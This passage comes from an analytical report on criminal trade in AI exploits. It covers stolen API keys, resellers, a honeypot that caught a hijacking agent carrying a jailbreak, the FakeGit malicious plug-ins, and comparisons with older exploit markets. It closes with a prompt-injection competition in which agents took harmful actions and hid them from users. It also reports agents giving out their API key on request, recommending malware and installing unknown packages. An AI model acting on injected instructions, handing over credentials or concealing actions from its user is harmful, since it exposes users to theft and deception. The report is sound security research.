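A website can also show agents different content from what it shows other visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the archive's crawler as one. A criminal could use the same kind of classification to send harmless pages to crawlers and instructions only to the agents he wanted to exploit, though these findings don't show that any of the sites were hiding an attack.

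These gaps probably cause the crawls to miss a larger share of criminals' instructions than of protesters', because a thief does better if only the agent he is trying to rob can see his instructions, while someone who objects to scrapers wants every crawler to read his message. The criminal share of hidden instructions is therefore likely to be higher than the crawls suggest, but we can't estimate how much higher from the crawls.

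## Attacks reported through stolen keys and malicious plug-ins

The web crawls found thousands of hidden instructions but no confirmed victim. Incident reports usually start with a victim or an attacker caught in the act, so they can show that an attack happened, whom it hit and what damage it did. They are a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because a company that investigates break-ins hears mostly from clients with large losses and never hears about thefts that nobody notices.

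Several victims of stolen access have reported very large bills. The biggest plug-in campaign may have reached far more people, but nobody has confirmed a loss from it.

### From a leaked key to somebody else's bill

According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, API keys often have no expiry date, so a thief can use one until somebody cancels it. Some developers accidentally leave keys in public code. Criminals also use infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Okta, which sells login systems, studied bundles of stolen data that criminals sell on forums and messaging platforms, looking for AI keys and the session tokens that keep a person logged in.

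Some buyers resell the access. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", servers that pool many keys and forward customers' requests to AI providers under other people's accounts. Customers buy credits at a fraction of the official price. Many are ordinary developers who want cheaper AI or are in regions that providers restrict. The provider charges the key's owner for every token, often with no upper limit, and the owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

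In cases that Unit 42 handled, thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports similar figures from Google and its incident-response company Mandiant, including some cases that passed $100,000 in a single day. The industry calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking". These are the worst cases, and neither company gives a typical bill or the number of clients affected.

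A bill run up with a stolen key can hurt a small firm more than a much larger bill hurts a big company. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports on three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. Someone using the stolen key ran up the $82,000 over two days in February 2026. The evidence is a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

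METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported an attack on one of its own researchers. In March 2026, the researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in an AI-written app had silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it, then used the key for three weeks.

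METR routinely sends AI companies very many requests, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. METR also wasn't paying for the requests and could not set a spending limit on that key. Staff eventually realised that the extra traffic wasn't from any of their tests, traced it to the server and replaced the credentials.

Attackers used a stolen METR API key to consume AI credits worth about $600,000 at normal prices (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). METR lost no cash because the model's developer had donated the credits. The developer paid for the computing, which presumably cost less than the price it charges customers.

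In May, somebody warned METR that another attack was under way. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. They used agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. An independent researcher found a flaw in one of these services that could have exposed unpublished data, and METR paid the researcher a bounty. The attackers had probed the same service, but METR saw no sign that they had found the flaw.

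### What resellers charge

Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. Some sellers hijack other people's accounts, while others sign up with false details, which costs the provider money but doesn't leave another customer with the bill. A low price is therefore weak evidence that a seller uses stolen keys.

CloseRouter, the reseller that offered the Chinese model GLM at about a twentieth of the official price, advertised both open-weight and commercial models at around ten cents per million tokens, according to Pogorelec, who doesn't report where the access came from. GLM is open-weight, so selling it cheaply needn't involve theft. The commercial models are harder to explain, because CloseRouter would have to get access from the companies that own them. It might use stolen keys or false sign-ups, or it might secretly substitute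 a cheaper model, as Unit 42 warns some transfer stations do.

*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night, a service with an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys.

In the winter of 2025–26, the security company Pillar Security traced how access to AI systems was stolen and sold. One set of machines searched the internet for exposed AI systems, a second checked which ones worked, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Techzine calls the research the first public documentation of such a campaign at scale.

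With discounts this large, a victim's bill greatly overstates what the thief earns. If METR's attacker had resold all $600,000 of usage, he would have taken in $300,000 at half the official price, or $30,000 at a twentieth of it. METR doesn't report whether he resold any.

### Attack tools that run on other people's models

A thief can also use the stolen access himself. MONST3R-AI, a tool advertised on a restricted criminal forum, scans other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the AI. The seller doesn't need to host a model or replace accounts that a provider closes, so his business is simpler than the chatbot sellers'.

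The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five per machine. Bitsight, whose researchers found the advert, took these numbers from the seller's own dashboard and couldn't verify them. Scanners often count an outdated program or a missing security setting as a finding, so five per machine could mean very little. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, which is reasonable but also true of many conventional scanners. Pogorelec mentions no buyer and no break-in.

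Bitsight also expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for such tools. The tool lets the buyer cap spending, and a thief who kept each key's bill low might avoid an alert triggered only by a sudden large charge.

Symantec, another security company, has better evidence of an attack tool in use. Its researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 somebody's agent tried to use it. Poireault (2026) explains in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent looks for AI models left open to the internet, then uses one to plan attacks on other systems, including stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners.

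The operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, which allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions also contained a jailbreak, because some exposed systems give access to commercial models that might refuse the instructions. A day later, a second request arrived with a hidden script for mining cryptocurrency. The decoy did not run the script or the agent's tools.

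This is strong evidence of what the operators intended, but it doesn't show that the agent could do it. Symantec received descriptions of about 74 tools, so the researchers could see what the model was supposed to have but couldn't watch it break into anything. The 127,000 requests that the decoy logged don't measure this agent's activity either. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings.

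Symantec found no new technique in the agent. It considers the combination important because an operator can give the model a goal and leave it to work, which lowers the skill required. That may be true for people who use the finished tool, but assembling it still took skill.

Other decoys have caught similar activity, so the Symantec case is probably not isolated. Zenity Labs saw three separate operators use its exposed models to run attack tools or do related work between March and May 2026. Sysdig described another case in which the attacker didn't exploit a software flaw, because the server answered anyone who contacted it. These companies all sell security products, and a decoy catches only attackers looking for easy targets. Their findings are still more convincing than a forum advert, because someone tried to use the stolen computing power.

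### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against a group of ten alleged resellers. It accused them of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into Azure OpenAI, its service that provides OpenAI's models to business customers. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws.

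Microsoft alleges that members of the group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' logins from public sources, altered what the AI services would do, and sold access with instructions for producing forbidden content, according to Claims Journal (2025). The buyers allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Buyers didn't need to know how to steal access or get around the model's safeguards themselves.

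By 10 January 2025, about three weeks after the lawsuit began, a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize one of the group's websites, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Anvilogic, a security company, reports that the seizure disrupted the group and set members against each other. In February, Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* named four defendants. They were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Microsoft said it had also identified two people in the United States, but it didn't name them.

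The complaint contains only Microsoft's allegations, and an early order to seize a website doesn't establish that any defendant broke the law. But Microsoft had to present its claims to a judge, unlike a company that publishes a blog post about an anonymous seller. Microsoft also owned the service under attack, so it could check its own records instead of relying on the sellers' claims.

### FakeGit

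FakeGit is a campaign that spreads malware through fake projects on GitHub. In *AgentBaiting* (2026), Island, which sells a web browser for companies, counted about 7,600 fraudulent repositories from roughly 6,600 user profiles. Over 800 of the repositories, about one in ten, posed as skills or MCP servers, so FakeGit is mostly an older campaign against programmers that has added AI plug-ins to its bait. The AI-themed part grew in March 2026 and peaked in April, when the campaign created nearly 300 such repositories.

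A typical fake copies the name and description of a real project and includes instructions to download and run a file. In one example that Island analyzed, the file was presented as an MCP server but didn't contain one. It started a program called SmartLoader, which installed the infostealer StealC. StealC can take passwords, active logins and other data from the computer, even if its owner has never used an AI agent.

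Island also measured more than 14 million downloads, the figure readers are most likely to misinterpret. The downloads came from about 200 repositories, an average of 70,000 each, and Island doesn't report how many were of fake plug-ins. One person or automated program can download the same file many times. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not every download led to an infection. The true number of downloads could be higher, though, because thousands of other repositories stored the malware in a way that leaves no public count.

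The report does not identify any infected company or any amount stolen. The Hacker News (2026) described the campaign as ongoing in July and mentioned two earlier warnings that year about fake MCP servers spreading the same malware. Microsoft has obtained a temporary court order in a case over internet domains linked to the StealC infostealer. The order could interfere with StealC but wouldn't remove the fake repositories.

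It isn't clear who runs FakeGit. Pogorelec attributes it to a group called Water Kurita, but Trend Micro uses that name for the makers of Lumma Stealer, a different infostealer that SmartLoader has also installed. The makers rent Lumma Stealer to other criminals, so they may not be the people who publish the repositories. Members of the forums that Bitsight monitors discussed how FakeGit works, and some may copy it without buying anything.

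### Why a registry spreads an attack faster than a forum

A plug-in registry, a public catalogue of skills or MCP servers, spares attackers most of the work of selling an exploit on a forum, where a seller has to find each buyer, win their trust and collect payment. Island found more than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories across several registries, but couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries also copied the attackers' installation instructions, which made the fakes look more trustworthy.

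AI assistants can then recommend the fakes to their users. When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for a well-known shop, both recommended the same malicious repository, which had just five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. In one run, Claude Code recommended a genuine skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions. In other runs, it recognised the malware and refused to recommend it. Island doesn't give the number of runs, so its tests can't be used to estimate how often assistants make this mistake.

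In these tests, the assistants gave the instructions to a user, who would still have had to run the file, though Island may be right that discovery "no longer requires a person at all". An agent with permission to install software could run the file itself.

Separate evidence indicates that agents do install unknown code. Schneier, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a study of 8,265 files that websites publish to guide AI systems. The researchers found that 120 of them referred to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that reported back when a computer ran them. A computer at a Fortune 500 company ran one within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The reports showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

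The 120 files (1.5%) in this experiment contained mistakes by website owners rather than existing attacks, and would become dangerous only if a criminal registered the names first. Similarly, *The Invisible Expansion of the Attack Surface* (Stevens) reports that Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the internet with no access control. The missing access control doesn't mean those servers were malicious.

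Of these counts, only Island's 600 listings concern known malware in plug-in registries. Island searched for one campaign and gives no total for the registries, so the share of plug-ins that are malicious can't be calculated from its figures. An audit to measure that share would also need to define "malicious" carefully. Google Cloud points out that the instruction files used by coding agents can be a security risk without containing any exploit code. An audit that looked only for malware would miss a skill with instructions to send away private files, but flagging every skill with access to private files would include many legitimate products.

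Removing a fake plug-in may be easier than removing a jailbreak copied across many websites. In one of Island's examples, the registry's instructions led back to a file on GitHub, so deleting that file would also disable the registry's copy. But the campaign averaged little more than one repository per profile, so closing a single account would achieve little. Removal also would not help anyone who had already run the malware.

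### How far these are attacks on agents

The cases differ a good deal in how much is known about them:

| Case | Who reported it | How long it ran | What stopped it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's stolen key | METR, the victim | Three weeks | METR replaced the credentials | Donated credits worth about $600,000 |
| Mexican developers' key | One of the victims | Two days | Not reported | A bill of $82,000, by the victim's account |
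| CloseRouter | Bitsight | Not reported | Nothing reported | None confirmed |
| MONST3R-AI | Bitsight | Not reported | Nothing reported | None confirmed |
| Agent caught by the decoy | Symantec | Two requests, a day apart | The decoy ran nothing | None confirmed |
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft, whose service it used | Not reported | A website seizure disrupted it | Misuse alleged, no sum reported |
| FakeGit | Island | Years, with AI plug-ins prominent from March 2026 | Nothing reported by July 2026 | None confirmed |

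Most of these attacks are ordinary theft or malware with a new target. When a thief uses a stolen key, the AI provider's system works as designed and answers what looks like a paying customer's request. FakeGit infects a computer the same way whether the bait is a skill or a program for reading CVs. The agent that Symantec caught takes over models whose owners forgot to restrict access, and it needs a jailbreak only when a model might refuse its requests.

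METR's attacker manipulated an agent into giving him the key by asking for it, but he could talk to the agent only because the login protection had failed. Sekoia, a security company, similarly recorded an attacker on one of its decoy servers who stole the server's credentials and also tried to misuse its AI agent. None of the cases in the table began with a hidden instruction on a web page or in an email.

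Familiar precautions should therefore prevent much of the damage. Unit 42 recommends spending limits and credentials that expire quickly, and Island advises companies to test new plug-ins on an isolated computer first. Both sell products that help with this, but companies can take these precautions without buying them. After an infection, the owner has to cancel active logins as well as change passwords, because StealC steals both.

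Malicious plug-ins may also be a source of stolen keys. Criminals look for AI keys in bundles of data stolen by infostealers, and FakeGit installs an infostealer on the computers of people looking for AI tools, many of whom probably have such keys. A reseller could then sell a key stolen through a fake skill, or a tool like MONST3R-AI could run on it, though none of these investigations traced a key from a fake skill to either use.

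## How this trade compares with older markets for software exploits

Criminals and governments were buying exploits for ordinary software long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured those markets much better than the trade in AI exploits. The most expensive software exploits stay secret for years, but jailbreaks have more in common with services that disguise malware from antivirus programs. A disguise can stop working within days, which is why many customers rent the service instead of paying once.

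Researchers have data from both markets on prices, copying and fraud, and weaker data on how long exploits keep working. Comparisons of exclusivity and of repairs to agents rely mostly on reasoning about how the exploits work.

### How long a secret exploit survives

The best figures come from a private group that looked for software flaws and wrote exploits for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calls the group BUSBY and uses records it provided of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is zero-day if the software's maker has not yet released a fix for the flaw.

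The researchers measured each exploit's life from when BUSBY found the flaw until an outsider made it public. They could use 127 of the exploits, many of which were still secret when the data ended. Averaging only the exploits whose flaws had become public would have left out the longest lives, so they estimated what share of exploits stayed secret after each year, fitted a curve that assumes a constant risk of discovery, and took the area under the curve as the average life.

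The exploits stayed private for an average of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years) and a median of 5.1 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed private for more than nine and a half years.

Ablon and Bogart also measured how often other people found the same flaws. In a typical year, 5.76% of BUSBY's stock became public. That is lower than the rate of about 13.5% a year implied by an average life of 6.9 years, assuming constant risk. The lower figure probably understates the yearly risk to an exploit that still works, because it is a median of yearly rates and includes exploits that the survival estimate left out, such as those that stopped working when the maker rewrote its code for other reasons.

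Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the collection is small and may not be typical. It adds that the study measures how often a secret flaw becomes public, not how often a rival finds it and also keeps it secret. BUSBY held back an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of ongoing operations. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might have, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary criminals keep.

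### Before and after disclosure

Exploits that attackers are already using seem to have less time left. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for files that exploited known flaws. A file that had reached a computer before the flaw was disclosed indicated a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which had not been known as zero-days. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

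This method can find only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, and the data covered four years, so the longest attacks may be missing. Even so, 312 days is a better match for a jailbreak in circulation than RAND's 6.9 years, because the lifespans in the BUSBY data include time when some exploits were not being used.

Most of the zero-day attacks hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, but once a flaw is disclosed, any criminal can learn where to look. Exploits turned up within 30 days of disclosure for 42% of the flaws that the researchers could link to malware on people's computers.

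Criminals later got faster at adopting new exploits. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found that exploits were appearing on a Russian forum sooner after the flaws were disclosed. *Office bugs on the rise* (2018) reports that 96% of attacks using Microsoft Office exploits in early 2018 relied on flaws no more than a year old. Criminals had started using three new programs for building such exploits, and older flaws that had been popular for years quickly fell out of use.

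A reliable figure for 2026 is harder to get. Most of the exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected are later than the actual exploitation, so an interval calculated from them would make criminals look slower than they are.

An exploit can also keep selling long after disclosure. Judging by the average dates in Allodi's data, sellers added an exploit to a package about a year and a half after the flaw became public. The software's maker had presumably released a fix by then, but the exploit still worked on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix.

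A published jailbreak differs from older software exploits in how soon people can use it and how quickly it can be blocked. The text is the exploit, so anyone who reads it can use it the same day, but the provider of a hosted model can block it for every user at once. If the provider does so, the jailbreak gets very little of the long period of continued use that kept old software exploits profitable. Nobody appears to have measured how much a jailbreak's use rises after publication.

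### What a one-week life does to the price

Forum members complain that jailbreaks now last a week or less. Compared with RAND's average,

2,521 days ÷ 7 days ≈ 360,

so a jailbreak that lasts a week lives about 1/360 as long as one of BUSBY's exploits. Much of that gap may come from secrecy. BUSBY generally kept its exploits to itself, while the complaints are about jailbreaks that people were already sharing. Against the 312 days of a zero-day attack, a week is about 1/45. How long a jailbreak lasts if its finder tells nobody is unknown.

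Suppose that any exploit earns its user $100 for each day it works. Over an average life, a BUSBY exploit would earn $252,100 and the jailbreak $700. The buyer also needs time to find a seller, agree on payment and test the exploit. If this takes two days of the jailbreak's week, the buyer can earn at most $500 from it, or 29% less. The same delay would reduce earnings from the software exploit by less than 0.1%.

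A buyer who wanted a working jailbreak all year would have to repeat this process 52 times and lose 104 days. A subscription saves him most of that time because the seller replaces the jailbreak when it fails. Subscriptions also benefit the seller. If finding a new jailbreak costs him $400 a week, selling it to one customer for at most $500 leaves little profit, but 50 subscribers could cover the cost at $8 each.

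But the ratio of 360 exaggerates the effect on price, because few buyers will pay now for what an exploit might do in six years. Ablon and Bogart report that leases on exploits typically last about two years, and one team told them that customers were happy with 12 months. The same team preferred its flaws to disappear after 18 months so that it could sell new ones. Jailbreak sellers may likewise get some of their repeat business because providers keep blocking their prompts.

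Governments and similar buyers usually paid $50,000 to $100,000 for an exploit, according to Ablon and Bogart. Spread over two years, that is about $480 to $960 a week. A subscription to the criminal chatbot Kriminal starts at $12.99 a month, or about $3 a week, so its seller would need at least 160 subscribers to earn as much per week as from one such buyer. The short life of a jailbreak can't alone explain a price gap this large. Breaking into a well-protected computer is also worth more than getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, and many customers can share the same jailbreak.

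### From selling exploits to renting them

Criminals rented exploits well before they had language models to misuse. An exploit kit is software that checks a website visitor's browser for known weaknesses and picks an exploit to match. Kits used to come with a one-off licence, and the price of one licence rose from $400 in 2009 to $2,200 by 2012. The makers of a newer kit, Blackhole, rented out a ready-made server instead and kept its exploits up to date.

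*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and traced 29% of them to the Blackhole exploit kit. The domains that delivered exploits from such kits stayed active for a median of 2.5 hours. Customers could move to a new domain and keep using the same kit, much as the operator of a criminal chatbot can replace its hidden prompt and keep it running.

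The trade in "crypters", which disguise malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it, is an even closer match. An antivirus company that detects one disguised file can update protection for all its customers, so crypter sellers face roughly the same problem as people who sell jailbreaks for hosted models. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 threads on the Exploit forum from 2020 to August 2025. Some sellers renewed their disguises every 24 to 48 hours and guaranteed them for three to seven days, with a free replacement if an antivirus program detected the file sooner. Forum members now expect a jailbreak to last about as long as these guarantees.

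One seller charged $1,100 for three months' use of a tool that produced these disguises, then offered its entire source code for $2,000, less than the price of six months' use. The code was presumably this cheap because the tool would soon be useless without someone to maintain it.

The trade in stolen access to AI models resembles another older market, the one for stolen logins. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) collected prices from two criminal marketplaces between 2019 and 2022. Access to everything stolen from an infected computer had a median price of $5, and a single online account cost $7. Stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents, which is cheap even by those standards. A stolen API key can be worth far more to a thief if its owner has set no spending limit.

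| Goods | Price | Terms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret exploit for governments | Usually $50,000 to $100,000 | Usually exclusive | Ablon and Bogart |
| Exploit package on a Russian forum, 2010–2017 | $100 to $8,000, average $2,417 | Sold or rented | Allodi |
| Blackhole server, 2012 | $50 an hour to $500 a month | Updates included | Grier and colleagues |
| Malware disguise, subscription | $20 to $3,000 a month | Frequent renewal | Jeannot and colleagues |
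| Malware disguise, exclusive | $8,000 to $12,000 a month | One customer | Jeannot and colleagues |
| Data-stealing malware, 2022 | $125 to $200 a month | Includes a control panel | Nurmi and colleagues |
| Kriminal chatbot, 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | Limited number of messages | ThreatDown |
| Prompt-injection kit, 2026 | From about $150 a month | No confirmed buyer | Proofpoint |

These prices come from different years, and most are asking prices rather than sale prices. They are enough to show that criminal AI products cost about as much as other rented crime tools and far less than secret exploits.

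Allodi also found that expensive software exploits were less likely to be used in large-scale attacks, and that exploits discussed more on the forum were more likely to be. The link with discussion gives some support to security companies' practice of counting forum posts about AI. But Allodi could compare discussion of a particular flaw with attacks on that flaw, whereas the companies count posts on broad subjects such as "agents" and have no comparable record of attacks.

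### Exclusivity and copying

Secrecy accounts for much of the price of a software exploit. A flaw in Adobe's Flash could sell for $30,000 to $50,000 on the criminal market, according to Ablon and Bogart. The packages in Allodi's data mostly exploited flaws that were already public, and none cost more than $8,000. Buyers of secret exploits generally demand that nobody else gets them, and one team of developers had only three or four customers.

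Ablon and Bogart estimate that the labour for an exploit costs about $30,000, based on a developer's salary and around 37 working days to find the flaw and write the code. This leaves out failed searches, testing equipment and other business costs, so the rest of the price isn't all profit. They still conclude that scarcity and usefulness affect the price more than labour does.

In Jeannot's study, ordinary subscriptions to malware disguises cost up to $3,000 a month, while exclusive ones started at $8,000. A disguise lasts longer if fewer people use it, because antivirus companies get fewer samples. Exclusivity should also help a jailbreak last, because a provider is less likely to notice one careful customer than thousands of people sending the same text. Researchers don't seem to have documented the price of an exclusive jailbreak, so this is only an inference.

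Administrators on the Russian forum stopped a member from selling a Windows exploit for $3,000 because it was already public or soon would be. The seller of EscapeGPT faced no such intervention when he charged for a hidden prompt much like a free one. His customers may have been paying for convenience, but some probably didn't know they could copy the prompt themselves.

Copying was common in the older markets too. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports that the security company Trail of Bits analyzed 18 exploits in the 20 leading crime packs and traced the crucial code in every one to a security researcher, a company's blog or an earlier espionage campaign. Criminals had done little original research, and Hughes and colleagues argue the same about the AI trade.

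Copying a jailbreak usually means pasting some text, while copying a software exploit can still take skill. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and one in ten exploits took more than 90. Criminals who start from published code have a much easier job, but they may have to adapt it to other versions of the software, and code that works in a laboratory can fail on a busy computer.

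### Whether buyers can judge the goods

According to Allodi, Herley and Florêncio argued in 2010 that underground markets have trouble surviving because nobody effectively enforces the rules. The trouble is worse when buyers can't judge quality. If half the jailbreaks on a forum work and are worth $100 each, and the rest are worthless, a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than $50. A seller who has to spend $60 to find a working jailbreak then gives up, which leaves a higher proportion of fakes and pushes the price down further, a process economists call adverse selection.

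Sellers of software exploits can't publish the details, because an exploit loses its value if everyone can see how it works. On the forum Allodi studied, many sellers gave the flaw's CVE number instead, so buyers could look up what the flaw allowed an attacker to do and check the seller's claims. In a sample of 50 posts, five of the nine adverts with CVE numbers showed signs of a sale, compared with one of the five that didn't describe the flaw at all. These numbers are tiny, but buyers elsewhere on the forum also asked for CVE numbers before they would deal.

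Forum rules helped as well. Allodi needed about six months to build an identity that the administrators would admit. The administrators also punished cheats, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received the goods. The Exploit forum has similar rules, and its moderators sometimes demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before crypter sellers can reopen their threads. Jeannot and colleagues report that experienced members still believe most crypter sellers are scammers or sell poor work.

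Jailbreaks generally have no equivalent of a CVE number. A buyer can easily test one on its target chatbot, but once he has the text he no longer needs the seller. Sellers can avoid this problem by renting out a chatbot with the jailbreak hidden inside, which lets customers judge the answers without seeing the prompt. However, Lin and colleagues got many such chatbots to reveal their prompts just by asking.

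An injection kit is harder to test than a software exploit. The buyer would need an agent with the same model, tools and permissions as the victim's, and even then one success wouldn't show how often the attack works. This may be one reason for the lack of confirmed sales. Proofpoint's explanation, that criminals still do well by tricking people, is at least as plausible.

The evidence of fraud and poor quality is much firmer, and includes the test purchases by Lin and colleagues. But a criminal business can survive poor work. Jeannot and colleagues cite an earlier study of a service that disguised malicious Android apps. The service earned an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 over six months, even though its disguises were mediocre.

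### Repairs that differ from patches

A software patch normally removes a particular flaw, and every exploit that depends on that flaw stops working on updated computers, but similar flaws nearby may survive. Outsiders had found flaws very close to those behind 24 of BUSBY's exploits, yet nine of those exploits were still secret in 2016.

Retraining a model usually makes a bad answer less likely instead of impossible. Suppose that an update cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 70% to 5%. Someone who can try it 20 times, with an independent chance each time, will still succeed at least once with a probability of

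1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A limit on repeated attempts would help here, but it would do less against an injection on a public web page. If 1,000 agents each read the page once, an injection with a 5% success rate would still hijack about 50 of them. Rewording an attack can also undo much of a fix, as it did for the best of the 2023 jailbreaks. A provider that reports a fix should therefore also report how often the attack and its variants still succeed.

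Many exploits stop working even though nobody set out to fix the flaws they use. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits failed because the vendor had changed the code for other reasons, and this had happened to 21 of BUSBY's 207 exploits. New AI models may have a similar effect. Fewer of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on the newer of two Claude Opus versions, but the count doesn't show how many Anthropic had blocked on purpose.

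Providers can repair a hosted model much faster than software makers can get people to install updates, but agents built on that model can remain vulnerable. A developer may keep using an older version of the model because a new one could break the product, and the provider's updates don't change which tools the developer has connected or remove a malicious plug-in from a customer's computer. Repairs to these agents probably spread more like updates to ordinary software, with a long wait for the slowest users. This is again an inference, because measuring the delay would require records of when developers changed their agents.

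Open-weight models have a closer parallel in the RAND data. Ablon and Bogart class 13 of BUSBY's exploits as "immortal" because they worked on products their makers no longer updated. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also stays the same. People who rely on abandoned software have a reason to replace it, but a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep the old model, and the jailbreak could easily last longer on that copy than the average exploit in BUSBY's collection.

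## What competitions and bounties find

Someone who discovers how to hijack an agent can sell the method to criminals, but may instead be able to enter it in a competition or claim a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

### The injection competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, held a three-week public competition in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time.

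The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. To win, the contestant had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the agent's action, and a language model judged the answer.

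Afterwards, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on every model that could handle them. The results for three models show how widely the success rates varied:

| Model | Success rate of all attempts in the competition | Success rate of the selected attacks when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the main scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Hijacking attempts succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%), followed by those operating a computer (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). The coding scenarios used transcripts of real work, which may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

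These rates exclude attacks that worked but that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the test on the final answer, which gives its 8.5% rate. The same calculation suggests that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate. A thief who needs only one quick payment may not care whether the victim notices soon afterwards.

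### Why the rates differ from those on web pages

The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could read the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could retry as often as they liked. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any filters that normally run alongside the models. In other ways the contestants' job was harder than a criminal's, since they couldn't adapt an attack to the agent's reply and the prizes were fairly small.

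Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed instructions taken from ordinary web pages in 1.6% of trials. The competition's success rate was twice as high, at 3.2%, even though it counts every failed draft by people who were still improving their attacks. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, or about one in 200. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time.

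A criminal would plant only the one attempt in 200 that worked. For a skilled attacker, the 0.5% rate therefore measures the work involved more than the risk to a victim. The rate on web pages is probably low because most of the pages' authors had done little work and the models had a simpler task.

### Attacks that work on several models

In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

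Whether an attack works on many models affects how it spreads, because a criminal often can't tell which model someone's agent uses. If every attack worked on only one model, a seller would need a separate product for each, and most of the attacks a buyer sent by email would fail. An attack that works on many models can compromise agents from several companies at once, and when one provider blocks it, only that provider's customers are protected. A seller might also find it worthwhile to make 200 attempts on the hardest model, since the resulting attack would probably work on the easier ones.

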